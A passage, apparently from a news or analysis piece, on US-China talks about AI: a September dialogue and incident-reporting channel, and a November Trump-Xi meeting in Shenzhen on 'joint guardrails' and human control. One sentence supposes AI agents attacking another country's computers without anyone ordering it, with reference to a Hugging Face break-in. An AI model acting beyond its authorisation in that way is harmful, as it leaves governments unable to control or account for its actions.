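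Talks between the United States and China have produced less. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel could help during a crisis like the Hugging Face break-in, if one country's agents attacked the other's computers and officials needed to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But it would not show either government how fast the other was developing AI.

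Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. None of these accounts includes a limit on how quickly either country develops AI, or any way for inspectors to check one.
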